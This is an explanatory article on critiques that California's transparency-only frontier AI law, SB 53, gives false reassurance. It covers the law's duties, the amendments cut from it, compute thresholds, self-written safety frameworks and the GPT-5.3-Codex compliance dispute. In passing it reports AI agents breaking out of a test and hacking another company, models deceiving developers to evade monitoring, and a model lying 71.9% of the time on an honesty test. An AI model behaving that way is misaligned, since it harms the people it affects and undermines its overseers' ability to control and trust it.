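# Critiques that transparency-only AI regulation offers false reassurance

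## What transparency-only AI laws are and why critics distrust them

A transparency-only AI law requires developers of AI models to disclose what they do about risk, but does not set a safety standard they must meet. The best-known example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which Governor Gavin Newsom signed on 29 September 2025 and which took effect on 1 January 2026. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's explainer *California's SB 53*, no other state had enacted a statute specifically on the safety of the most advanced models. SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish their safety plans and report serious incidents to the state, but it gives no official the power to stop a dangerous model. Critics say such laws make the public and legislators feel safer than they are. Defenders consider them a sensible first step for a government that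 still knows little about the technology.

A frontier AI developer is a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models of its day. SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations, which costs hundreds of millions of dollars or more. Only a few companies train models at that scale, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta.

These companies know far more about their models than any government does. They choose the training data, run most of the safety tests, and use new models internally before outsiders see them. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Newsom commissioned, cited an index that scored 14 major developers on their openness in 2024. The average score was 47% for information about risks, 31% for information about safeguards and 15% for information about the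 effects of models once in use. Outside researchers could fill only part of the gap, because many companies' terms of service forbade the kind of probing that safety research needs. Bommasani and colleagues also point out that developers do not fully understand the risks of their own models, so even a candid company cannot disclose all of them.

### Disclosure and three stronger tools

A law that requires only disclosure leaves the company to decide how safe its product should be. In 1966 American cigarette makers had to start warning on each pack that smoking may be hazardous to health, but they could go on selling the same cigarettes.

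A safety standard takes part of that decision away. California's building code requires each step of a household stair to be at most 7.5 inches high and at least 10 inches deep. A builder who makes the stairs steeper violates the code even if they describe them accurately.

Liability makes a company pay for harm after it happens, and the prospect of paying gives the company a reason to take care beforehand. In 1998, the four largest American tobacco companies settled with 52 state and territory attorneys general for an estimated $200 billion to $240 billion over the first 25 years. Liability's weakness is that someone has to suffer the harm first, and a large enough catastrophe could cost more than the company responsible is worth.

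Requiring approval before release puts the burden of proof on the seller. A pesticide maker, for example, has to submit toxicity studies to the Environmental Protection Agency and wait for the agency to register the product. This is the strongest of the tools, but it also demands the most from the state, because officials must know enough to judge the evidence. For frontier AI, the companies have most of that knowledge, and defenders of disclosure give this as their main reason for starting with disclosure.

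Real laws mix these tools. For example, if a disclosure law punishes a company for breaking its own published plan, the plan acts something like a standard, though the company wrote it.

### How California came to choose disclosure

California's legislators first passed a stronger bill, State Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, in August 2024. It covered models above the same 10^26 threshold whose training cost more than $100 million. The final text, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), would have required developers to build in a way to shut a model down before they began training it, and to write and follow a safety protocol. It would have banned the release of a model that posed an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, meaning mass casualties, at least $500 million of damage from certain causes, or comparably grave harm. Developers would have had to hire an outside auditor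 every year and report safety incidents within 72 hours. If a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety, the attorney general could have sought damages and a penalty of up to 10% of the cost of the model's training compute, or up to 30% for a repeat violation. A new state body, the Board of Frontier Models, would have approved regulations under the law.

The bill combined disclosure with a standard and with liability. Developers would have judged the risk themselves, without needing a licence, and been held responsible later for a bad judgment. Some people who worry about AI risk thought the bill mild. In *Newsom Vetoes SB 1047*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz remarked that its safeguards mostly came down to having a policy, publishing it and following it.

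Eight of California's members of Congress opposed SB 1047, writing to Newsom that the dangers behind it were "hypothetical", according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He vetoed the bill on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024), in *SB 1047 Veto Message*, objected that it "could give the public a false sense of security" because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might turn out to be as dangerous. He also asked for rules based on firmer evidence. The charge of false reassurance therefore entered the California debate as an objection to the stricter bill's scope. It applies equally to SB 53, which uses the same computing threshold and adds a revenue test for its heavier duties.

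After the veto, Newsom convened a working group led by Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace and Jennifer Tour Chayes of the University of California, Berkeley. Their report (Bommasani et al.) appeared in June 2025 and endorsed no particular bill. It starts from what other scientists had called an evidence dilemma, in which governments may entrench useless rules if they act early but may act too late if they wait for proof. The working group proposed a "trust but verify" approach in which developers would share what they know and independent people would test what they had shared.

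"Transparency alone is insufficient," Bommasani and colleagues wrote, and their historical cases show why. Tobacco companies confirmed the harms of smoking in their own research while paying for public statements that stressed doubt. Researchers at ExxonMobil forecast global warming with considerable accuracy while the company called such forecasts speculative. Knowing the facts did not lead these companies to share them with the public, and a duty to publish would have helped only if someone could have checked what they published against those facts. The working group also acknowledged the worry that companies might pursue openness without making real improvements, which some scholars call "transparency washing". Its members replied that public disclosure makes accountability much more likely when there are clear standards and a concrete plan for using the information.

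Senator Scott Wiener rebuilt his next bill, SB 53, around these recommendations. In a July 2025 press release, *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure*, he presented the new duties as a way to turn the companies' voluntary promises into law. He adopted more of the working group's advice on disclosure than on verification, and the enacted law neither requires an outside audit nor sets a level of safety. The staff of the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection wrote that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards" for what developers disclose.

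Supporters accept that this approach is incomplete. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie report by Ziosi and a dozen other contributors (2026), calls SB 53 a critical first step that further policy should follow, and values it mainly as a source of evidence for that policy. Cuéllar, who had helped lead the working group, co-wrote the report and has since joined Anthropic.

### What would count as false reassurance

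A law or document gives false reassurance when it raises people's confidence in their safety by more than it reduces their risk. A critic who makes this charge has to show both that people feel safer because of the law and that it has not made them safer to the same degree. A law that everyone knows is weak may be a poor law, but it does not give false reassurance.

Evidence about risk is easier to find than evidence about confidence. Evidence about risk would include safety plans too vague to test, dangerous events that stay hidden despite the law, and companies that behave as they did before it. Evidence about confidence would include surveys in which people rate AI as safer once they hear of the law, customers who accept a published safety plan as proof of safety, or officials who reject a stronger measure because a law already exists.

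The critics have studied risk much more than confidence. *California's Disclosure Gambit*, a January 2026 blog post from Stanford Law School, argues most bluntly that a law like SB 53 would not have prevented the Chernobyl disaster but would have created "an appearance of regulatory oversight". It cites financial disclosure, which did not prevent the 2008 crash, and nutrition labels, which have not ended obesity. These examples show that disclosure can fail to solve a problem, but not that it made anyone complacent or that matters would have been no worse without it.

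The limited evidence on whether these laws falsely reassure the public points both ways. Governor Newsom said that SB 53 "does a little, not enough", according to *Why SB 53 Would Be Inadequate As A Federal Standard* (2025), a brief from the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI). That remark hardly reassures the public. But in 2026, after OpenAI's agents had broken out of a test and hacked another company, Mission Local asked his office about the veto of SB 1047, and a spokesperson replied that the question ignored SB 53. One press statement is thin evidence, but it is an example of what critics fear, which is that officials will use a modest law to answer demands for a stronger one.

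Developers publish documents called model cards with their new models. In an earlier analysis of the bill, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection (2025) observed that these cards vary so much in depth that they can give a "false impression" that some models are inherently safer than others.

### Three objections

Alignment pessimists think that advanced AI is likely to escape human control unless governments stop its development or sharply limit it. In their view, a published safety plan changes nothing about the model, and nobody knows how to control a system much more capable than its makers, so even an honest plan describes precautions that will fail when they matter most. If a developer finds a catastrophic risk in a model already in use, SB 53 does not require it to reduce that risk. Companies meanwhile continue to race, and voters may take the law as a sign that the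 danger is being managed. Milder versions of the pessimists' demand for a halt or strict limits have spread well beyond them. By September 2026, more than 1,000 employees of leading AI companies had signed a letter calling for a slowdown.

Accountability advocates want enforceable standards and outside checks. ARI calls SB 53 a good first step but says it lacks systematic verification, so enforcement depends on a news story, a whistleblower or an attorney general's suspicion. The law also sets no minimum standard, so a company could comply by publishing a plan to do essentially nothing about catastrophic risk. A company can also drop an inconvenient commitment by publishing a new version of its plan. ARI would add audits, standards that an agency can enforce and update, and emergency powers. It was arguing specifically against using SB 53 as a model for federal law, because amending a statute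 is much harder for Congress than for California's legislature.

Industry critics argue that the duties add costs without improving safety. When SB 53 was before the Assembly in July 2025, the trade group Chamber of Progress complained that companies would spend time documenting speculative dangers instead of addressing demonstrable ones, and that publishing details of weaknesses could help attackers. The California Chamber of Commerce and its allies borrowed Newsom's words to argue that the bill would give a false sense of security, because sorting developers by size burdens careful large companies and misses small ones with dangerous models. They cited the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a smaller firm can build a powerful model. Legislators later narrowed the bill, so some of the detailed complaints no longer apply, but the general complaint about costs without benefit does not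 depend on the bill's details.

The pessimists and the accountability advocates want more law, while the industry critics want less. A finding that disclosure achieves little would therefore support all three groups' criticisms without resolving their disagreement. Whether it justified adding powers to the law or repealing it would depend on whether stronger tools would work better and what drawbacks they would have.

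### The chain from disclosure to lower risk

Publishing a document does not in itself make a model safer. For disclosure to reduce risk, five things have to happen.

1. The law covers the right firms, meaning those whose models could do the damage. Computing power is a rough guide to this, and Bommasani and colleagues recommend it at most as a first filter.
2. Those firms say something informative and true. A vague plan can be accurate and useless, and a detailed one can be wrong, either because the company shades the facts or because its tests missed the danger.
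3. Someone outside the company checks it. Journalists and academics can compare one published document with another, but they usually cannot see whether staff followed the plan.
4. Someone can act on what the check turns up. That may be a prosecutor with a penalty to seek, a customer who can go elsewhere, or a legislator who can write a better law.
5. The company changes its conduct, by testing longer, adding safeguards or holding a model back.

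If any link fails, the effect stops, but the published documents look the same. This could create false reassurance without anyone lying. If each of the five links held four times in five, independently of the rest, all five would hold about one time in three. In practice the links depend on each other. For example, a company that expects no one to check its disclosures has less reason to be candid. Bommasani and colleagues hope for a "race to the top", in which companies compete to look responsible, but they expect it to come from disclosure combined with third-party verification.

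Defenders can also point to a slower route, in which the fourth link is the legislature. Even if no company changes course in the meantime, legislators can use what they learn from disclosure to write a stronger law. This route fails if they treat the existing law as a reason to leave the subject alone. The checks below test these links against SB 53 and its first year in force: whether the law binds the companies, whether anyone verifies what they publish, whether danger comes to light, whether the race slows, whether stronger law follows, and whether the result is worth the cost.

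## What California's SB 53 requires and what it leaves out

SB 53 applies to developers that have trained, or started to train, a frontier model, defined as one trained with more than 10^26 computing operations. Under the text of the law, the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), that count includes later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as well as the original run. A developer that, together with its affiliates, had more than $500 million in revenue in the preceding calendar year is a large frontier developer and has heavier duties. Revenue alone does not bring a company under the law, so a software company that earns $50 billion a year but has never started to train a frontier model has no duties under it. A start-up that trains one but falls below the revenue threshold has only the lighter duties.

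Most of SB 53's duties apply only to a company's frontier models. Suppose a large frontier developer also releases a smaller model that took 9 × 10^25 operations to train. The company does not have to publish a transparency report on that model. If the model causes a serious incident, the law encourages the company to report it but does not require it.

The duties concern only catastrophic risk. The 50 deaths or serious injuries, or the $1 billion in damage, must come from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things:

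- gives expert-level help in making or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- commits a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight
- evades the control of its developer or user.

A fall in a company's share price does not count as damage. The definition also leaves out lawful activity of the federal government and risks from information that people could easily find elsewhere.

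### The framework

A large frontier developer has to write a framework, publish it on its website, put it into practice and comply with it. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten topics:

1. building national standards, international standards and industry best practice into the framework
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and testing whether a model has reached them
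3. applying safeguards in light of those tests
4. reviewing the tests and safeguards before it releases a model or uses it extensively inside the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. updating the framework, and deciding when a modified model needs a new report
7. protecting unreleased model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft or tampering
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
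9. making sure through internal governance that staff carry all this out
10. managing risks from its own internal use of models, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

SB 53 requires a company to describe how it "approaches" third-party assessment, for example, but does not require it to hire an assessor. The legislature's staff read the bill as requiring developers to explain "whether and how" they manage catastrophic risk.

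The company must review its framework at least once a year. If it makes a material change, it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of the change. A company can therefore drop a commitment and explain why up to a month later, and no official has to accept the explanation.

### Reports on new and internal models

A frontier developer must publish a transparency report by the time it releases a new or substantially modified frontier model. Smaller developers need only give their website, a way to contact them, the release date, the languages and types of output the model supports, its intended uses, and any restrictions on use. A large frontier developer must also summarize its catastrophic risk assessments, their results, the extent to which outside evaluators took part, and the other steps it took under its framework. It can put all this in its model card or a longer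 system card. Because the report can come out at the same time as the model, outsiders aren't guaranteed any time to examine it before the release.

SB 53 requires no public report on a model that only the company's own staff use. Instead, large frontier developers must send Cal OES a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another "reasonable schedule" that they choose and communicate to the office in writing. The office must limit access to staff with a specific need to know, and the summaries are exempt from the state's public records law.

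### Incidents, false statements and redactions

A frontier developer has 15 days from discovery to report a critical safety incident to Cal OES. There are four kinds:

- someone gains unauthorized access to a frontier model's weights, alters them or steals them, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk materializes and causes harm
- the developer loses control of a frontier model, and death or bodily injury results
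- a frontier model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

Only SB 53's clause on deception can cover a near miss. The other clauses apply only after harm has occurred, which mattered when OpenAI's agents hacked another company in 2026.

If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, the developer has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police. The report to Cal OES needs only the date, the reason the event qualifies, a plain description, and whether it involved internal use. Members of the public can also report incidents, but Cal OES has to review only the developers' reports. It may pass reports on to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies.

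SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about the catastrophic risks their frontier models pose or how they manage those risks. Large frontier developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their frameworks. Statements made in good faith are exempt, but only if they were also reasonable in the circumstances.

Developers may redact their published documents to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe and justify each redaction as far as those concerns allow, and keep the full text for five years. SB 53 has no equivalent to the clause in SB 1047 that would have let the attorney general ask for unredacted copies.

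SB 53 lets employees who manage the risk of critical safety incidents take concerns to the attorney general or federal authorities, and it bars their employer from retaliating. This protection is broader than the rest of the law because it covers dangers from any general-purpose model a frontier developer makes, including models below the computing threshold.

### The penalty

A large frontier developer faces a civil penalty of up to $1 million per violation, depending on severity, if it

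- fails to publish or send a required document
- makes a prohibited false statement
- fails to report an incident
- breaks its own framework.

The maximum penalty under SB 53 is 0.2% of the revenue threshold for a "large" developer, and only the attorney general can sue to collect it. The law leaves other legal remedies in place, so people harmed by a model could still sue under existing law.

SB 53's penalty clause covers only large frontier developers. A start-up with $400 million in revenue that trained a frontier model, hid a deadly incident and lied about the risk would break the law but face no penalty under it. Its employees could still sue if it retaliated against them for speaking up.

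Enforcement also depends on the attorney general's budget. According to the Office of Senate Floor Analyses' *SB 53* (2025), the state Department of Justice expected to need eight staff and about $2 million a year, and said it could implement the bill only with extra funding. That estimate included reviewing incident reports, a task the final bill gave to Cal OES.

### What SB 53 leaves out

SB 53 sets no minimum safety standard and requires no outside audit, as accountability advocates complain. Companies choose their own danger thresholds and safeguards.

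SB 53 also does not generally require a company to reduce a risk it has found. If a test shows that a new model could help someone build a biological weapon, the company must summarize the result in its transparency report, but it may still release the model. The company must add safeguards only if it promised them in its framework. The legislature wrote in its opening findings that collective safety will depend partly on developers "taking due care", but those findings do not impose a duty of care.

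SB 53 gives no official the power to delay, withdraw or shut down a model. SB 1047 would have let the attorney general ask a court for an order against a developer. Under SB 53, the attorney general can seek only civil penalties when a developer breaches its disclosure duties. Courts can issue orders in retaliation cases, but only to protect the employee.

Finally, SB 53 gives no agency a general power to make rules. Cal OES can adopt regulations only to designate federal incident-reporting rules that developers may follow instead of California's. It cannot specify how detailed a framework must be or tighten the duties as models improve. Cities and counties cannot impose such requirements themselves, because SB 53 overrides any local law adopted in 2025 or later that specifically regulates how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk.

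### What legislators cut in 2025

In July 2025, two months before the bill passed, Senator Wiener agreed to amendments that would have closed some of these gaps. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) lays out the amendments in full. The most important would have required a yearly outside audit of whether a company had followed its safety plan, and whether the plan was clear enough for anyone to tell. The committee's staff compared letting companies assess themselves to letting students grade their own exams. They delayed the audits until 2030 because there were so few qualified AI auditors.

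Amendments of 5 September removed most of the stronger provisions. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's second analysis, also titled *SB 53* (2025), attributes the narrowing to "opposition concerns". The table compares the July amendments with the law as enacted.

| Subject | July 2025 | As enacted |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | A large developer's general-purpose models, with an explanation of any it excludes | Only models above 10^26 operations |
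| Revenue test | $100 million | $500 million, for the heavier duties |
| Outside audits | Yearly from 2030 | None |
| Maximum penalty | From $10,000 to $10 million, depending on intent, danger and repetition | $1 million for any violation |
| Theft of model weights | Always reportable | Reportable only if death or injury results |
| Model deceives its developer outside a test | Always reportable | Reportable only if it shows materially increased catastrophic risk |
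| Model first reaches one of the company's danger thresholds | Reportable | Not reportable |
| Cyberattacks | Attacks a model conducts or assists | Attacks without meaningful human oversight |
| Assessments of internal use | Public | Confidential summaries to Cal OES |
| Updating who is covered | Attorney general, by regulation | Legislature, on the Department of Technology's advice |

Smaller changes to the wording also reduced what the bill required. The July text required safety plans to describe each topic "in specific detail" and to state what the company would do when a model reached a danger threshold. It also required companies to disclose whether they could promptly shut down the models they controlled, and to give their reasons for releasing each new model. The final text dropped all of these requirements, along with whistleblower protections for contractors.

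Some of the September changes strengthened the bill. They added the yearly review and an explicit duty to comply with the framework, and extended basic duties to frontier developers below the revenue test. The penalty change lowered the maximum for the most serious violations but raised it for minor ones. In the July version, the $10 million maximum applied only to a repeated, knowing violation that created a serious danger. A company that unknowingly filed a report late, without causing harm, faced at most $10,000 and had 30 days to fix a first offense. The enacted law has no such grace period and sets a $1 million maximum for every kind of violation. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology trade groups objected that a company could owe $1 million for a paperwork error, and asked for at least 60 days to correct mistakes.

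The narrowed bill passed the Assembly by 59 votes to 7 and the Senate by 29 to 8, according to LegiScan's *CA SB53* (2025).

### Whether today's leading models pass the threshold

SB 53's limit to models above 10^26 operations has become more important since 2025, because it is unclear how many leading models pass that threshold. Brookings' *What is California's AI safety law?* puts the threshold several orders of magnitude above current models and concludes that no model meets it. It also counts five to eight companies under the law, apparently because it treats high revenue as another way to qualify. Under the statute, computing power alone determines coverage, and revenue affects only how heavy the duties are. If no model met the threshold, SB 53 would cover only companies that had started to train a model that would.

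Outside estimates contradict Brookings. Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) identifies Grok-3, which Elon Musk's xAI released in February 2025, as the first model in its data above 10^26 operations. Extrapolating from past trends, it projects about 30 such models by the start of 2027, with scenarios ranging from roughly 10 to 80. In October 2025 the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace reported that analysts placed only a few models above the threshold, including recent ones from OpenAI and xAI, and expected other major developers to follow soon. David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, put leading models at roughly 10^27 operations in late November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026).

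A few days later, Anthropic disclosed that many of its models were smaller than outsiders had assumed. Its co-founder Sam McCandlish said on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026 took less than 10^26 operations to train, including some that had advanced the state of the art, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), from the Chinese technology site IT之家. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, states that the figure includes reinforcement learning, as the statute's count does. A commenter there pointed out that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, may still have used more, since McCandlish said only "most".

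These claims are compatible. Some leading models almost certainly exceed the threshold, so Brookings is wrong, but many very capable ones do not. SB 53 does not require transparency or incident reports for those models, even if a large frontier developer built them. McCandlish attributed much of the recent progress to better algorithms, not just more computing power, which suggests this gap in coverage could widen. He also said relying on this threshold alone had left an incident involving the AI company Hugging Face outside the rules.

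The threshold can miss risky models from other companies too. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace noted that DeepSeek's latest models fell below it, even though US government tests suggested that attackers could hijack them far more easily than they could hijack comparable models from OpenAI and Anthropic.

Anthropic called the threshold of 10^26 operations a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has proposed 10^25 for large developers. The European Union's AI Act treats a model as posing systemic risk by default at that level. Sacks objects that the lower threshold could impose costs on smaller developers and give richer ones an advantage. The July 2025 version of SB 53 would instead have required a company that had trained one model above 10^26 operations to also cover its smaller models in its safety plan and reports, unless it explained why they posed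 no material catastrophic risk.

Outsiders cannot easily verify any of these figures. IT之家 reports that companies generally keep training computation secret for competitive reasons, and SB 53 does not require them to publish it. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, notes in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that developers also rarely share how well their models predict text after the first stage of training, which is a related measure. When a developer reveals too little, Epoch AI has to estimate computation indirectly. In practice, each company judges for itself whether its model is a frontier model. The attorney general could challenge that judgment, but would first need a reason to doubt it.

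### The reports due from January 2027

SB 53 requires the California Department of Technology to recommend, by 1 January 2027 and every year after that, whether to change the definitions of a frontier model, a frontier developer and a large frontier developer. The department must consider whether people outside a company could verify that the law covers a given model. It can only advise, so lowering a threshold in these definitions would require a new act of the legislature.

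Beginning on the same date, Cal OES must produce a yearly report on the critical safety incidents it has reviewed, and the attorney general must produce one on whistleblower reports. Both go to the legislature and the governor. They must combine and anonymize the information, so readers will not learn which company had an incident. A Cal OES report that lists no incidents could mean that nothing serious happened, that companies failed to report, or that events fell outside the narrow definition or involved models below the threshold.

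California also has to decide how much detail it expects in frameworks and how officials should sort incident reports by urgency. Ziosi and colleagues argue that the state's early decisions will shape how it manages these risks for years. However, state agencies have no general power to make rules, so they can do little to make those decisions binding.

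## Can a company be held to a safety framework it wrote itself?

SB 53 requires large frontier developers to follow safety rules they write themselves. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) objects that a company could lawfully promise to do essentially nothing, or drop a promise by publishing a new version of its rules. ARI slightly overstates the first point but is right about the second.

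### How little a framework can promise

A company whose published framework read only "we do nothing" would probably break the law. The California Legislature defined a framework as "documented technical and organizational protocols to manage, assess, and mitigate catastrophic risks". A statement that no such protocols exist does not fit that definition. The penalty clause covers any failure to publish a "compliant" document, so the attorney general could sue.

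However, a company would not have to write much more to comply. It could say that its safety team tests each new model with methods the team considers suitable, sets danger thresholds in light of the results, and applies whatever safeguards it judges necessary. It could also say that it hires outside assessors when it sees a need. A court might decide that a document with so little detail is not a protocol, but SB 53 contains no standard for judging adequacy, and legislators deleted the July draft's requirement for "specific detail".

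Stanford Law School's *California's "Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act" Gap Analysis* reaches a similar verdict. It rates SB 53 against ten principles on a four-level scale and never gives it the top mark. It rates the law "partial" on three principles, "vague" on five (including safety and accountability), and zero on two. The zeros are for data stewardship and explainability, which legislators did not try to regulate in this law, so the overall result makes SB 53 look worse than it is. The low mark for safety is more relevant because it reflects the lack of any ban on releasing a dangerous model.

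ARI's complaint about revisions is stronger, because SB 53 does not limit how often a company may rewrite its framework or how much it may remove.

A revision does not excuse an earlier breach, though. Suppose a company's framework rules out releasing a certain kind of model, the company releases one on 10 March, and it deletes the promise on 20 March. It still broke the framework that was in force on the day of the release. The company must also be honest about its reasons for a revision, because the ban on misleading statements covers what it says about managing catastrophic risk. If it dropped a safeguard to save money, it could lawfully say so, but it could not claim that tests had shown the safeguard to be useless.

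### The duty to comply

Defenders of SB 53 reply that a weak legal duty is still better than a voluntary promise. At a 2024 summit in Seoul, the major American AI companies promised world leaders that they would maintain safety frameworks and follow them. Gallagher recounts in *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, an article for the watchdog group the Midas Project, that xAI at first published little more than placeholders and released a fuller version six months after its own deadline. It faced no legal penalty for the delay.

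SB 53 changed this by requiring a company to "comply with" its framework as well as publish it. When Anthropic endorsed the bill, it said the requirements would formalize what it and many competitors already did, and that companies would face monetary penalties if they broke their commitments. ARI accepts that SB 53 makes companies legally accountable for their own commitments.

This duty has some force. The attorney general can sue over a broken promise without showing that anyone was hurt. A breach of the framework is also a violation of the act, so the whistleblower protections cover a safety employee who reports it to the attorney general. Before 2026, an employee who noticed that a company had skipped a promised test could cite only a breach of company policy.

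Published promises could also matter in lawsuits over harm, which SB 53 still allows. A person injured by a model could sue for negligence and offer the framework as evidence of the precautions the company thought necessary. If the company had promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and then skipped the test, it would struggle to argue that nobody could have expected one. The injured person would still have to prove that the missing test led to the injury, and SB 53 does not make breaking a framework proof of negligence. But damages after a serious accident could far exceed $1 million, so lawsuits may be a bigger threat to some companies than the penalty.

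### Why vague promises are safer

These legal risks give companies a reason to promise less, since a company that breaks a precise commitment may have to pay and can avoid that risk by not making the commitment.

Imagine two companies whose models might help someone build a biological weapon. Company A's framework reads: "If a model scores above 50% on our biological weapons test, an outside laboratory will try to defeat its safeguards for at least 14 days. We will not release the model while any method the laboratory finds still works." Company B's framework reads: "We evaluate biological risks before release and apply appropriate safeguards, consulting outside experts where useful."

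Both models score 60%. Each company gives a laboratory three days with its model, and on the second day the laboratory finds a way around the safeguards. Both companies release their models on the fourth day without fixing the problem, because they think few people would have the skill to exploit it.

Company A has broken its framework twice, by cutting the test short and by releasing the model. The attorney general could prove this with the score, the dates and the laboratory's report. Company B evaluated the risk, applied safeguards and consulted experts. To win a case against it, the attorney general would have to persuade a court that the safeguards were not "appropriate", and the law sets no standard for judging that. Both models are equally dangerous to the public, but only Company A is likely to be penalized. If a third company promised 14 days of testing and stopped after ten, it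 would also be in breach, even though it tested for longer than Company B.

Vague wording would not protect Company B if it lied. If it falsely wrote in its transparency report that outside experts had found no way around its safeguards, the attorney general could sue.

Gallagher describes a framework that xAI published in August 2025, before SB 53 took effect. It ruled out deploying any model that lied more than 50% of the time on the MASK honesty test. A week later, xAI released Grok Code Fast 1, which lied 71.9% of the time. Because xAI had set a numerical limit, anyone could see the conflict, and xAI had to argue that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding.

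Google's framework committed the company to new safety evaluations when an update brought "a material increase in performance". After a February 2026 update, Gemini 3's Deep Think mode scored 84.6% on a difficult reasoning test, compared with 31.1% for Gemini 3 Pro. Google first told the Midas Project that the evaluations of the older model still applied, and later said it had run additional ones. A critic can argue that such a large jump was obviously material, but the framework sets no numerical threshold for a material increase.

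The ban on misleading statements may also discourage candor. Executives who discuss catastrophic risk in an interview, podcast or blog post take on a small legal risk that they could avoid by saying nothing. This effect is probably modest, since companies already had commercial reasons to avoid the subject, and the law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith. Companies have to say something about catastrophic risk in their frameworks and transparency reports, so there the ban mainly deters lies.

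Companies could no longer choose to promise little if someone else wrote their safety frameworks. Gallagher's model is American accounting, in which a nonprofit board of experts writes the standards and a federal regulator oversees the board. The AI policy writer Dean Ball counters that SB 53 is arguably stronger for not prescribing standards, because the technology changes too fast for policymakers to define the best ones. His argument is persuasive for technical details such as test scores, which can go out of date with the next model, but weaker for basic procedures such as naming the person who can stop a release.

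### Separate documents for the law

Anthropic and OpenAI now each publish one document to meet their legal duties and another for their wider safety policy. Anthropic released its legal document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, shortly before SB 53 took effect. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which succeeds the safety framework it first published in 2023, describes itself as voluntary. Gallagher considers the compliance framework much thinner than the voluntary policy because it defines tiers of risk without tying binding safeguards to them. Anthropic says the compliance framework does explain its approach to safeguards, and that much of the document grew out of practices the company had followed for years.

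OpenAI similarly published its *Frontier Governance Framework* on 28 May 2026 to explain how it meets its regulatory obligations. In the announcement, OpenAI (2026) said its older Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach and included practices "that go beyond current legal requirements".

These documents fit the prediction that companies will promise less where a promise is enforceable, but they do not prove it. Both companies also have to satisfy European rules, so they might want a single document organized around several governments' requirements. OpenAI's new document, for example, covers harmful manipulation, which is not one of SB 53's catastrophic risks. Whatever the motive, a reader could easily assume that the law enforces the more detailed voluntary policy.

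It is unclear whether a company can decide which of its documents is binding. SB 53 defines a framework by its content, so the attorney general could argue that any published protocols for managing catastrophic risk count, whatever the company calls them. The company could answer that the law requires one framework and that it has identified that framework. Anthropic says it meets such requirements through public documents "including" the compliance framework, which leaves open whether others count.

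Even if the voluntary policies fall outside the duty to comply, the ban on misleading statements still applies to them. A company that falsely claimed to have followed its voluntary policy would be misleading the public about how it manages catastrophic risk. But if the company stopped following the policy without saying so, the attorney general would have a harder case to make.

### The dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex

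The first test of the duty to comply came within six weeks of SB 53 taking effect. In early February 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach "high" risk for cybersecurity under the company's *Preparedness Framework*. The Midas Project alleged that this rating required special safeguards against misalignment, that OpenAI had released the model without them, and that it had therefore broken California law. These safeguards are meant to stop a model from deceiving its developer, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do.

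The two sides disagreed about when the safeguards applied, according to *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026). The Midas Project thought a high cybersecurity rating was enough to trigger them. OpenAI said they applied only when high cyber risk occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for extended periods. It called the framework's wording "ambiguous" and said it had clarified its intent in the safety report published with the model. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, replied that the wording did not look ambiguous to him. Gallagher adds that Zvi Mowshowitz and the AI safety writer Steven Adler reached the same conclusion.

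OpenAI also had to show that the model lacked long-range autonomy. It relied on indirect tests and the judgment of internal experts, including its Safety Advisory Group, and acknowledged that it had no definitive way to measure that autonomy. The Midas Project replied that an earlier, less advanced OpenAI model had already achieved the world's best scores on benchmarks of autonomous work. It also argued that if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release.

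OpenAI told Nolan it was confident it had complied with SB 53. The attorney general's office said it was committed to enforcing the state's laws, including its new AI transparency laws, but would neither confirm nor deny an investigation. SB 53 sets no deadline for the attorney general to act on a complaint and does not require a public answer.

If the case reached court, OpenAI could not defend itself merely by showing that it had sincerely misread its own framework, because the good-faith exemption covers false statements, not breaches of a framework. An honest mistake might still justify a smaller penalty. The court would have to decide what the disputed sentence meant. Courts often interpret an ambiguous contract against the party that wrote it, but SB 53 has no such rule for frameworks. The attorney general would also have to show that training GPT-5.3-Codex took more than 10^26 operations,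 and OpenAI does not have to publish how many it used.

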